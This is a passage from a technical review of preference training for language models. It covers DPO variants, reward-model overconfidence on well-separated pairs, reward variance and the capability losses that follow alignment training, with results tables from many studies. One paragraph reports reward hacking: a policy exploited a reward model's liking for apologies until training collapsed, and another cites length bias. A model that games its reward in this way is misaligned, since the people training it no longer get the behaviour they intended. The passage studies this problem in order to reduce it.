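Li and colleagues then compared ranking accuracy with text quality across 17 UltraFeedback runs that started from Llama-2-7B. The more accurately a run ranked held-out pairs, the less often Skywork-Reward-V2 scored its answers above the original model's. The rank correlation was −0.78, or −0.79 with a second reward model, ArmoRM.

The 17 runs use very different losses and fall into two groups. Six runs, which used DPO or a loss with a supervised term, ordered 63% to 66% of the pairs correctly, and their answers won on 52% to 68% of prompts according to Skywork-Reward-V2. The other eleven ordered 67% to 76% correctly but won on only 6% to 26%. Within this second group, the published figures give a correlation of only about −0.3, so most of the overall −0.78 reflects the difference between the groups. The accuracy measure may also favour the second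 group, because it appears to use average log-probability per token, which SimPO and the per-token loss train directly and DPO doesn't.

Where the displaced probability went was at least as good a guide to quality. Li and colleagues measured the share that went to the original model's ten most likely tokens, and its correlation with win rate was +0.74 for Skywork-Reward-V2 and +0.87 for ArmoRM. Shi, Land and Locatelli had already identified a fall in the total probability of the most likely tokens as a warning sign in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They also found that wider likelihood gaps between chosen and rejected responses don't necessarily improve performance and can make it worse.

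Most of these models had no supervised fine-tuning before preference training, so the two runs from the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B are the most relevant to ordinary practice. Both used the published SimPO settings, one for three passes over the data and the other for nine. Held-out ranking accuracy was 67% after three passes and 75% after nine, while the trained model's win rate under Skywork-Reward-V2 fell from 63% to 34%. ArmoRM gave almost the same figures. No single token came close to dominating the output, so the text got worse without collapsing. Because only the length of training differed, this comparison is better evidence than the correlation over 17 runs, although it rests on one seed and nine passes is unusually long.

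## Separated pairs in reward-model training

Much of the damage described so far depended on where a language model's probability went. Explicit reward models let researchers study the loss's effect on separated pairs without that complication, because they output scores, and raising one response's score doesn't require lowering another's. They train on the same kind of pairs with the same logistic loss, so a pair whose chosen response leads by 3 has a gradient weight of 0.047, as it would under DPO.

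Reward-model training has no reference model, so the sign of the margin always matches the order of the scores, and a pair is separated when its chosen response has the higher score. Further training can still change the scale of the scores, the hidden states that produce them, the model's confidence on mislabelled pairs and the features it relies on.

### Doubling every score

Suppose raters' choices among responses A, B and C follow the Bradley-Terry model with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. One reward model has learned these rewards, and another has learned 4, 2 and 0.

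| | True scale | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Predicted share of raters who prefer A to B | 73% | 88% |
| Average loss on labels that all agree with the ranking | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Average loss on new ratings | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Variance of the three scores | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| Probability of A under the best policy, at β = 1 | 67% | 87% |

The last row assumes that the reference model gives the three responses equal probability.

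If every recorded label agrees with a reward model's ranking, doubling the model's scores lowers the training loss. The doubled scores do worse on new ratings because raters disagree with the ranking more often than those scores predict. Doubling therefore worsens calibration (the match between predicted and actual frequencies) but leaves accuracy unchanged.

A policy trained on the doubled scores concentrates more on A. This helps if A is the best response, but the policy concentrates just as much on the top-scoring response when its score is a mistake. The exact solution of the RLHF objective depends only on the reward divided by $\beta$, so doubling $\beta$ as well would cancel the change. Uniform growth in scale therefore affects the policy only if the developer neither adjusts $\beta$ nor normalizes the scores.

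### The one-pass rule

Many developers train reward models for a single pass over the data, partly because of an early finding at OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Nine responses give 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, a single pass made the reward model overfit. When they instead processed all the pairs from a prompt together, the model no longer overfit, and its validation accuracy and loss improved greatly.

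Since accuracy improved along with the loss, this was overfitting and not just a growing reward scale. Both arrangements used the same pairs and the same logistic weight, but shuffling spread a response's pairs over as many as eight separate updates. The likely cause is therefore repetition rather than the push on separated pairs itself. The models also hadn't fitted the tastes of particular labelers very closely. In a five-fold test, they predicted the choices of labelers outside the training group with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for those inside it.

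*HelpSteer3* (2025) still follows the rule of training for a single pass. Its reward model for edited responses had the lowest validation loss at step 80 of 94. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), reward models trained for five passes in one analysis, and their accuracy on evaluation data did not fall significantly. These findings are compatible because wider gaps between the two responses' scores can raise the loss without changing accuracy.

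*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) attributes the rising loss to comparisons that appear only a few times. In its example, response 1 has a true reward of 1, and responses 2 and 3 have rewards of 0. The data compare responses 1 and 2 a thousand times, but responses 1 and 3 only once. The thousand comparisons are enough to estimate the gap between responses 1 and 2 accurately. The single comparison has a 73% chance of favouring response 1, and the loss on it is lowest when the winner scores infinitely higher than the loser. In the 27% of cases where response 3 wins, minimising the loss therefore places it infinitely far above response 1, the best response.

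Reward-model training has the same weakness that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues identified in DPO. If a pair has only one label, training pushes the gap between the two responses' rewards toward infinity, whether or not the comparison is easy.

Zhu and colleagues then tested reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on HH-RLHF prompts and responses. They drew new labels at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, so they knew the true reward. The test loss began to rise after one or two passes through the training data. They tracked loss but not accuracy, so the rise could come from worse ranking, overconfidence or both.

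### Strong, ambiguous and mislabelled pairs

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, split their results by how well separated the pairs were. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF in different random orders and defined each training pair's "preference strength" as the average of its ten score gaps. This average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, meaning that the models, on average, scored the rejected response higher even after training on those labels.

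Preference strength closely tracked label quality. On validation data, GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the labels on the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% on pairs with a strength near zero, and only 16.4% on the 500 with the lowest.

Wang and colleagues then divided the training data into ten equal groups by strength and trained a new reward model on each:

| Training group | Accuracy on validation pairs |
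|---|---|
| Weakest 20% of pairs | worse than guessing |
| Next 20% | about 50% |
| Upper 60% | clearly above guessing |
| Strongest 10% alone | good, but not the best of the ten |

When they flipped the labels of the weakest 20%, models trained on those pairs improved markedly, so many of the labels were probably wrong.

The strongest tenth of pairs provides the closest evidence here to a direct test of separated pairs. On that group, the training loss quickly fell to almost zero while the validation loss rose. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned surface patterns. Softer labels kept the training loss from approaching zero and improved performance significantly.

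This supports the idea that training only on very easy pairs produces a poor reward model. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, because the validation pairs covered the whole range of strengths and the training pairs didn't. A model trained only on lopsided pairs will naturally be too confident about close ones. Ordinary training also includes close pairs, and the lopsided ones soon lose most of their weight.

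Two examples from Wang and colleagues show how much the weights can differ. In one pair, a refusal to provide a singer's home address scored higher than a response that provided it, by an average of 9.16. In another, which Wang and colleagues consider mislabelled, the average gap was −5.86. The corresponding weights are about 0.0001 and 0.997. The mislabelled pair therefore has roughly 9,500 times the weight of the easy one, and it keeps nearly all of that weight until the model starts to fit the wrong label. So the danger of fitting bad labels comes mostly from pairs that the model has not separated.

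*Reward Lightning* (2026), a study of video generation, reports that the standard loss often produces sizeable score gaps on tied pairs. A version of the Bradley-Terry model that includes a probability for ties keeps those gaps close to zero while preserving wide gaps on pairs with a clear preference.

A reward model that relies on surface cues can harm a policy trained on its scores. In an example from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had learned to score apologies highly, and the policy exploited this until the reinforcement learning collapsed. Length is a more common cue. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.488 between length and reward for a standard reward model on the hard cases of RM-Bench, a test that sets style against quality. Building the score from a sparse set of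 non-negative factors reduced the correlation to 0.123. Neither result shows that the cue came from separated pairs, although reward models plausibly learn such shortcuts most easily from lopsided pairs.

### Hidden states that move apart

A reward model's score is the inner product of its last hidden state $h$ and the vector $w$ of a final scoring layer, plus any constant. The gap between two responses is therefore

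$$\Delta = w^\top (h_w - h_l)$$

The reward gap between the two responses in a pair can grow in three ways: the reward head's weight vector $w$ gets longer, the responses' hidden states move further apart, or the difference between those states lines up better with $w$. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, found that the length of $w$ hardly changed in four models, starting near 1 and ending between about 0.98 and 1.005. The distance between the hidden states grew throughout a single pass over the training data, and so did its spread across pairs.

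Hong and colleagues regard the growing spread in the length of hidden states as a major cause of "over-optimization". They use the term for cases where a reward model gets better on familiar prompts and responses from familiar language models, while its accuracy on new prompts or responses from new models stalls or falls. This is closer to a failure under changed conditions than to overfitting in the statistical sense. They trained Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models on 51,200 UltraFeedback pairs labeled by ArmoRM, then tested them on old and new prompts, with responses from the 17 language models in the training data or from four others. On new prompts, one standard reward model's rank correlation with ArmoRM was 0.705 for responses from the 17 familiar models and 0.587 for responses from the other four.

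The experiments also varied how the loss treats separated pairs. A hinge loss, which stops widening the gap between chosen and rejected scores once it reaches a fixed size, sometimes beat the logistic loss with unfamiliar writers. Adding terms that raise chosen scores and lower rejected ones consistently reduced accuracy. Both results fit the idea that driving scores too far apart is harmful, but the hinge loss's advantage wasn't reliable. Dividing the score gap by the size of the two scores, which removes the reward for simply making scores larger, made results worse in every setting.

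Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, examined what distance does to the updates themselves. In the scoring layer, the size of a pair's gradient is exactly

$$\sigma(-\Delta)\,\lVert h_w-h_l\rVert$$

and they derive a similar upper bound for the rest of the network. This is the reward-model version of the cancellation between similar responses in DPO. A separated pair with a gap of 2 and a distance of 30, for example, gets an update of $0.12\times30=3.6$ in this layer. A misranked pair with a gap of −1 and a distance of 4 gets only $0.73\times4=2.9$, although its gradient weight is six times as large.

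Xie and colleagues grouped real pairs with nearly the same score gap and found that gradients grew with distance within each group. Across the categories of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients. That makes sense because a correct program and one with a single bug are almost the same text.

Their method, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the average distance divided by the pair's own distance. In the example above, the misranked pair would then get six times the update of the separated one. They trained two small models on 80,000 pairs from each of two datasets:

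| Model and training data | Reasoning, standard loss | Reasoning, NormBT | Average, NormBT minus standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.4% | 80.7% | +1.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7% | 76.9% | +2.3 |
| Gemma-2B, Skywork | 77.5% | 80.7% | +1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 67.1% | 74.6% | +1.2 |

The last column compares the unweighted average of the four RewardBench categories. Among the pairs on which the two Gemma models trained on Unified-Feedback disagreed, NormBT's advantage was largest when the responses were closest together. The lower weight on pairs with distant responses did little harm to performance on those pairs.

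NormBT's gain is good evidence that the standard loss devotes too much of its update to pairs with very different responses. But NormBT also reduces the weight of such pairs when the model ranks them incorrectly, so the gain doesn't show that the pairs it already ranked correctly were doing harm.

### What each remedy does to a separated pair

Most remedies change the gradient weight, but in different directions. The next table gives the weight at three score gaps. Label smoothing here treats 10% of labels as wrong. The row for data smoothing, Zhu and colleagues' method, gives the weight just after the labels first change.

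| Loss | Gap of 0 | Gap of 3 | Gap of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.50 | 0.047 | 0.002 |
| Required margin of 3 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.047 |
| Loss multiplied by 10 | 5.0 | 0.47 | 0.025 |
| Label smoothing | 0.40 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Data smoothing | 0.15 | 0.014 | 0.0007 |

Adding a margin to the loss makes training push harder on pairs the model already separates. *Llama 2* (2023) subtracts a margin from the score gap inside the logistic function, and the margin is larger when the rater expressed a stronger preference. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ratings of 5 and 2 give a margin of 3. A pair with a score gap of 3 then gets the same weight as a pair with no gap would get without a margin. In Meta's tests, the margin term improved accuracy on the more clear-cut comparisons but also pushed scores towards two extreme clusters, especially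 when the margin was larger. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) dropped the term because the improvement shrank as the data grew.

Another kind of margin multiplies the whole loss. In the scheme that *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes, the factor is 1 for a slight preference, 3 for a clear one and 10 for a strong one. A strong pair at a gap of 3 then pushes about as hard as a slight one at zero. If gradient on easy pairs were very harmful, this ought to be a bad idea. Xie and colleagues included a multiplier of this type in their comparison, along with several other remedies, on Gemma-2B:

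| Loss | RewardBench average | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.3% | 75.4% |
| Required margin | 71.2% | 73.0% |
| Multiplied loss | 72.5% | 78.1% |
| Label smoothing | 70.0% | 72.3% |
| Hong and colleagues' score penalty | 72.2% | 74.4% |
| NormBT | 73.6% | 80.7% |

The multiplied loss did no worse than the standard one, and label smoothing, which reduces the score gap in pairs that are already well separated, did worst. These are single results from a small model, so differences of a point or less mean little, but they don't suggest that weakening the training signal on separated pairs is the most important way to improve a reward model.

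Despite the poor result for label smoothing, Wang and colleagues found that soft labels helped. They trained on only the strongest tenth of the data, where the main risk is overconfidence. Across a whole dataset, uniform smoothing also weakens the training signal from close pairs, and Xie and colleagues attribute its low reasoning score to this. Adding NormBT to label smoothing raised the average from 70.0% to 73.5%.

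Data smoothing adjusts the labels pair by pair. The first pass uses the recorded labels. After each pass, the new label is a mixture of the old one and the model's own prediction:

$$y \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,y + \eta\,\sigma(\Delta)$$

Zhu and colleagues used $\eta=0.7$ with language models. A pair that ends the first pass at a gap of 2 gets a new label of 0.92. Its gradient would reach zero at a gap of 2.4, so training on that label can widen the gap only slightly. A pair that ends at −2 gets a label of 0.38, which mildly reverses the original preference. This helps if the original label was wrong, but it also reverses correct labels on hard pairs. In the equations they analyze, a pair of responses with conflicting labels eventually settles at a tie, so the guarantee of accurate scores covers only a limited training time.

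In their experiments, the test loss kept falling with data smoothing past the point where it began to rise with standard training. They then trained a 125-million-parameter policy on each reward model. The true reward began to decline after a few thousand steps with the standard reward model, but kept growing with the smoothed one. For both reward models, they used the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, so early stopping alone had not solved the problem.

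Early stopping limits how far the score gap can grow for any pair, not just separated ones. Zhu and colleagues show why this is useful in a simple setting. After one gradient step from equal scores, the gap between two responses is proportional to the difference in their net wins, so a response compared once can't score far above one compared a thousand times.

The InstructGPT researchers centred the scores before reinforcement learning by shifting them all by a constant so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. This changes neither the gaps between scores nor the best policy. Hong and colleagues instead add a penalty during training, which they define as the square of the batch's average score. This penalty directly pushes every score in the batch by the same amount, so it would leave each pair's gap unchanged. But the gradient they give is proportional to each response's own score,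 which would shrink large scores and pull well-separated pairs back together. Only this gradient, not the penalty as defined, clearly has the effect their explanation requires.

Whichever version it was, the penalty improved agreement with ArmoRM in all four of their held-out settings. On RM-Bench, an eight-billion-parameter model showed a trade-off:

| Strength of the penalty | Hard cases | Normal cases | Easy cases | Overall |
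|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

Another group trained the public model in the first row, but the trend is also clear in the three models that Hong and colleagues trained themselves. The penalty hardly changed overall accuracy, but it made the model less dependent on style, which helps when the better response has the plainer style and hurts when it doesn't.

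### When a more accurate reward model teaches less

Accuracy alone does not determine how well a reward model trains a policy. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over responses the policy is likely to write, also matters. If the reward model gives all of these responses nearly the same score, the policy gets almost no gradient, even if the scores rank the responses perfectly. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a set amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power of −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this lower bound tenfold.

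They tested this with a Pythia-2.8B policy and ArmoRM as the true reward. Five reward models trained on different mixtures of responses from the policy and from UltraFeedback. A sixth kept ArmoRM's exact ranking but compressed the differences between scores. The table shows some of them:

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
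|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback's responses | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with compressed scores raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes, training on one imperfect reward model worked better than training on ArmoRM directly. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The second correlation is negative partly because the compressed model was included. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94.

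Wider margins on separated pairs do not necessarily help the policy, even though they spread the scores out. Doubling all scores quadruples the variance, but Razin and colleagues put every reward model on the same scale before comparing them, so a uniform increase would not have affected their results. The relevant spread is also among the policy's own responses rather than among the training pairs. The model trained only on UltraFeedback's responses ranked those responses well but separated the policy's responses poorly.

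High variance mostly helps by making training faster. With longer training on an imperfect reward, the true reward levels off sooner and can fall. In a second experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest gains in its own score. Those gains did not carry over to the true reward because the model was inaccurate.

Regularized reward models have generally produced somewhat better policies. *reWordBench* (2025) trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores, and outputs produced using it won up to 59% of comparisons against those produced using a standard reward model. When a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy was trained with a reward model that used Hong and colleagues' penalty, its true reward kept rising through five passes of reinforcement learning. With the standard reward model, the true reward stopped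 rising halfway through.

In the same experiment with the eight-billion-parameter reward models, the penalty raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 only from 8.4% to 9.0%, which is within the sampling error of about one point. Average length changed much more, falling from 2,180 with the standard reward model to 1,337 with the penalty. Both reward models had almost the same overall accuracy on RM-Bench, so the shorter answers probably come from the penalized reward model's weaker preference for style and length, which overall accuracy doesn't show.

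## Which explanation fits the measured capability losses

Im and colleagues measured average losses of 1.6 to 3.3 points after DPO. Chance is unlikely to explain them, since sampling error in such a change is roughly half a point. Mistral's scores fell on all seven tests. Llama's fell by 4 to 10 points on five of them but rose on MMLU and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short passage.

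These runs only weakly penalized moving away from the reference model, with $\beta=0.01$ for Llama and 0.03 for the other two. At 0.01, a pair's log-probability gap has to widen by 200 nats before its gradient weight falls to 0.12, so DPO kept widening the gap on pairs long after the model had separated them.

Arithmetic often gets worse too. Liu and colleagues tested several preference-trained models on GSM8K, including models trained with KTO, which uses single responses labeled good or bad instead of pairs, and ORPO, which combines a preference term with supervised training. The table shows the models' GSM8K scores and their length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

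| Method | Llama, chat | Llama, arithmetic | Mistral, chat | Mistral, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | | 75.7 | | 38.8 |
| KTO | 33.1 | 77.5 | 14.9 | 46.6 |
| ORPO | 38.1 | 75.3 | 14.7 | 43.1 |
| DPO | 48.2 | 75.4 | 20.6 | 31.8 |
| SimPO | 53.7 | 70.7 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| FocalPO | 54.7 | 72.6 | 22.5 | 33.0 |

The methods that did best at chat generally did worst at arithmetic, possibly because they changed the models more. But the KTO, ORPO and SimPO models were public releases, so their training also differed in other ways.

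Evidence from larger models is thin. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continual training of frontier models, states that supervised fine-tuning quickly degrades general capability, even with general data mixed in, and that DPO is much more robust. This robustness is relative to supervised fine-tuning, so DPO may still have caused some loss.

### Holding up the chosen response

If the damage comes from where probability moves, keeping the chosen response's probability up should prevent it. Two remedies mentioned earlier, a supervised loss on the chosen response and DPO-Positive's penalty, do this directly. Im and colleagues' method, N-DPO, instead penalizes changes in the combined probability of both responses:

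$$R=\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar p_\theta(y_w)+\bar p_\theta(y_l)}{\bar p_{\text{ref}}(y_w)+\bar p_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)^2$$

Here $\bar p$ is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, which adjusts for length, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. N-DPO also averages log-probabilities over tokens inside the DPO loss. N-SimPO adds the same penalty to SimPO.

In the invented pair from the start, the chosen response averages −1.00 nats per token and the rejected one −1.25. Their adjusted probabilities are 0.37 and 0.29, which sum to 0.65 before rounding. If both responses lose one nat per token, the sum drops to 0.24 and the penalty is $\lambda$. If the rejected response's adjusted probability drops almost to zero, the penalty vanishes only when the chosen response's rises to 0.65. The model can therefore move probability from one response to the other without a penalty,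 but it is penalized for lowering both.

In practice, the penalty anchors the two responses in the pair. Im and colleagues present it as a way to stop probability from leaking to unseen responses, but that is only loosely true. The adjusted probabilities of all possible responses don't add up to one, so holding the total for two of them steady doesn't determine what the others receive.

The next table shows changes from the starting model, in percentage points. "Tests" is the average over the seven benchmarks, and "chat" is the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

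| Method | Mistral, tests | Mistral, chat | Llama, tests | Llama, chat | OLMo, tests | OLMo, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −2.8 | +5.5 | −3.3 | +2.9 | −1.6 | +4.5 |
| N-DPO | −1.0 | +7.3 | +3.0 | +6.1 | +0.7 | +5.4 |
| SimPO | −3.3 | +8.2 | +1.1 | +7.9 | −0.7 | +0.7 |
| N-SimPO | −3.4 | +7.9 | +3.7 | +6.7 | −4.8 | +4.2 |
| DPO with supervised loss | +3.9 | +1.9 | +0.5 | −14.7 | −4.9 | −1.8 |
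| DPO-Positive | +0.8 | +0.1 | +1.4 | −2.9 | +1.3 | −0.1 |

N-DPO beat DPO on both measures for all three models. The other remedies were less reliable. N-SimPO lowered OLMo's score by 14 points on the easier of two sets of science questions. The supervised loss gave Mistral the best test scores in the table and OLMo the worst, and Llama's win rate fell from 18.8% to 4.1%. A poor choice of settings may explain that drop, because Im and colleagues report two very different results for this combination on the older AlpacaEval, 76% and 94%.

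DPO-Positive caused no average capability loss on any model, but it also didn't improve chat performance on any of them beyond the margin of error. It may have preserved the models' abilities mainly by limiting how much they learned.

N-DPO's success is also hard to attribute to the penalty alone, because length normalization could account for much of the difference in test scores. Im and colleagues tested length-normalized DPO without the penalty, but only on chat, where adding the penalty raised the length-adjusted win rate by 0.7 to 1.9 points.

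### When the chosen responses hold steady

In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B with length-normalized DPO and a supervised loss on 549 pairs about financial filings. The supervised loss kept the chosen responses about as likely as before, and at least 96% of the reward margin came from making the rejected responses less likely.

Yuan then tested the model on three tasks with short, strictly formatted answers and averaged the results over eight training seeds.

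| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in the correct answer's log-probability, nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract three details from a filing | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.15 |
| Write a tool call | 98.8% | 95.2% | −1.04 |
| Sort a query into one of five categories | 93.8% | 63.6% | −1.47 |

The chosen responses stayed likely, but that evidently didn't protect correct answers to other prompts. Memorization doesn't explain the lost capability either, because the average margin was almost the same on training and held-out pairs (7.12 and 6.98). Yuan didn't run a comparison without the supervised loss, so that loss might have reduced the damage or caused part of it.

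Most of the harm came while the pairs were separating, and the small updates afterwards added little. Query-sorting accuracy had fallen by 12 points when the average margin reached about 1, and by 35 points at about 3. It then recovered slightly as the margin grew to nearly 7. At a margin of 3, a pair's weight is less than a tenth of its starting value. Yuan used a constant learning rate with no warmup, which may have caused some of the early loss.

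### A few tokens carry most of the fall

Im and colleagues also measured changes in the log-probabilities of individual tokens. After DPO on Llama, most changed by less than 2.5 nats, but the worst token in a typical response fell by about 10. For Mistral and OLMo, they counted a token as an outlier if it fell by more than 2 nats and was among the worst 5%. Multiplying the number of outliers by their average fall gives their contribution to the net decline.

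| Model and loss | Average change per token, in nats | Share of the fall from outliers | Average change on the seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, DPO | −0.30 | 68% | −2.8 |
| Mistral, N-DPO | −0.48 | 63% | −1.0 |
| Mistral, SimPO | −0.93 | 51% | −3.3 |
| Mistral, N-SimPO | −0.81 | 53% | −3.4 |
| OLMo, DPO | −0.16 | 68% | −1.6 |
| OLMo, N-DPO | −0.38 | 60% | +0.7 |
| OLMo, SimPO | −0.06 | 54% | −0.7 |
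| OLMo, N-SimPO | −0.06 | 43% | −4.8 |

The concentration is real, but the size of the fall in token probability doesn't predict how much ability a model loses. N-DPO lowered the average token's probability more than DPO did on both models, yet the models kept more of their abilities with N-DPO. On OLMo, SimPO and N-SimPO lowered it by almost the same amount but had very different test results. The figures don't separate chosen from rejected responses, so part of the fall may be the intended drop in rejected responses. Even so, they weaken the case that displacement in general causes the damage. They are still consistent with a narrower explanation, in which the damage depends on which responses gain the probability.

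The outliers are mostly ordinary tokens. On Mistral, the most common ones under both DPO and N-DPO were full stops, line breaks and "the". On OLMo, line breaks were the most common by a wide margin. Changes in punctuation and layout would produce this pattern, but a list of tokens can't show whether the model also lost knowledge.

### Removing or restraining separated pairs

Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, came closest to testing separated pairs directly in a text model. For each pair in HH-RLHF, they measured the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' average log-probability per token under the reference model. Each pair's risk score was the size of this gap, multiplied by 0.75 if the model favoured the chosen response and by 0.25 if it favoured the rejected one. They split the pairs into five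 equal groups by risk score and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on each group.

| Group | Average loss on five ability tests | Gain in ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0.08 | 3.33 |
| Second | 0.37 | 3.46 |
| Third | 0.52 | 4.02 |
| Fourth | 0.84 | 3.33 |
| Highest risk | 3.48 | 1.75 |

Training on the highest-risk group caused four times as much damage as training on the next group and improved the model's ranking the least. This is good evidence that pairs with extreme gaps are harmful, and probably that well-separated pairs are too. But the top group can contain both correctly ranked and misranked pairs, because a pair that the model ranks correctly by 1 nat per token has the same score as one it misranks by 3 nats. The gap can't have caused the damage through the initial gradient weight, since that weight is 0.5 for every pair at the start of DPO. When the gap is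 large and positive, the rejected response is often very unlikely, and the squeezing effect is strongest for very unlikely responses. Short responses are another possible cause, because their per-token averages vary more.

Kim and colleagues built a selection method, BALIGN, from this risk score and two others, one for the difference in length and one for similarity to general test material. They compared it with other ways of choosing 5% of the data. On the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, training Llama on all the pairs lowered its average ability by 5.42 points. Training on a random 5% lowered it by 1.08 points, and training on BALIGN's 5% lowered it by 0.93. Most of the reduction in capability loss therefore came from using less data. BALIGN had a clearer advantage in ranking accuracy, which rose by 10.8 points, compared with 7.0 for the random sample.

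Selective DPO, which keeps the pairs that are easiest to predict from the rest of the data, lost 5.41 points with the same 5% budget, about as much as training on all the pairs. Its pairs are consistent with one another, so their gradients may add up where those of a random sample would partly cancel. If so, easy pairs could do more harm by moving the model further, but Kim and colleagues don't report how far each model moved.

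*DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, an image-reading model, with DPO after removing the easiest 10%, 25% or 50% of the pairs. It estimated how easy each pair was by combining two scores: how much better the chosen response matched the image, and how much more likely that response was under a vision-language model. GQA tests visual reasoning with open-ended answers, and SeedBench uses multiple-choice questions about images.

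| Training | GQA | SeedBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 62.0 | 66.1 |
| DPO, all pairs | 45.3 | 57.7 |
| Easiest 10% removed | 53.4 | 50.3 |
| Easiest 25% removed | 53.3 | 51.1 |
| Easiest 50% removed | 56.3 | 52.2 |
| DA-DPO | 59.8 | 64.8 |

Removing easy pairs recovered about half or more of the loss on GQA but worsened the loss on SeedBench. Simply calling easy pairs harmful or useful doesn't explain both results.

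DA-DPO itself did better on both tests. It keeps every pair and multiplies the reward margin by a factor between 1 and 2, with the largest factors for the easiest pairs. This gives easy pairs less weight, as Qiu and colleagues describe it, but only later in training. A factor of 2 doubles a pair's gradient at a margin of zero and cuts it to about a tenth at an ordinary DPO margin of 3. DA-DPO therefore works much like a soft cap on the margins of pairs the model already separates.

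Two things weaken the comparison. The DPO model in the table was another group's release, so its training may have differed. The factor also averages about 1.5, which works like raising $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.3 for the whole dataset and keeps the model closer to its reference. Qiu and colleagues did train their own DPO baseline for the newer LLaVA-OneVision, and it lowered GQA from 59.6 to 55.0 and SeedBench from 75.8 to 73.7, while DA-DPO scored 59.2 and 75.6. The benefit is real, but showing that it comes from the easy pairs would require a plain DPO run with $\beta=0.3$.

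### Drift and ordinary forgetting

Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, whatever the training loss. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either supervised learning or reinforcement learning, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's output probabilities on the new task had moved from the original model's, measured as a KL divergence. This explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-classification experiment, where measures of weight change explained 34% to 58%.

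In the small experiment, supervised learning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the training labels were constructed to be fully correct and as close as possible to the original model's outputs. This is strong evidence that distance from the original model matters more than the algorithm, at least in that setting.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship across several models, methods and datasets, with a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and the drop in performance on other tasks.

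Drift would explain why training on a random 5% of the data did much less damage than training on all of it, and why the strongest chat methods tended to lose the most arithmetic ability. The N-DPO results fit this explanation less well. Im and colleagues chose a learning rate about three times as high for N-DPO as for DPO on every model, and the tokens they tracked on Mistral and OLMo lost more probability with N-DPO, yet test scores were better than with DPO. They didn't measure KL divergence, so N-DPO may still have changed the models less in the ways that affect test scores.

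### Responses from the model itself

In *RL's Razor*, reinforcement learning moved the model less because it trained on responses the model had just written. Shenfeld and colleagues checked whether pushing down bad responses could explain the difference instead. They compared four methods on the science questions:

| Method | Where the responses come from | Pushes bad responses down? | Forgetting |
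|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | current model | yes | low |
| Reinforcement on correct answers only | current model | no | low |
| SimPO | fixed outside sources | yes | high |
| Supervised fine-tuning | fixed outside sources | no | high |

Training with SimPO caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning, so the source of the data mattered more than lowering the probability of rejected responses. This is evidence against the view that rejected responses cause most of the capability loss, although it comes from one task and one small model.

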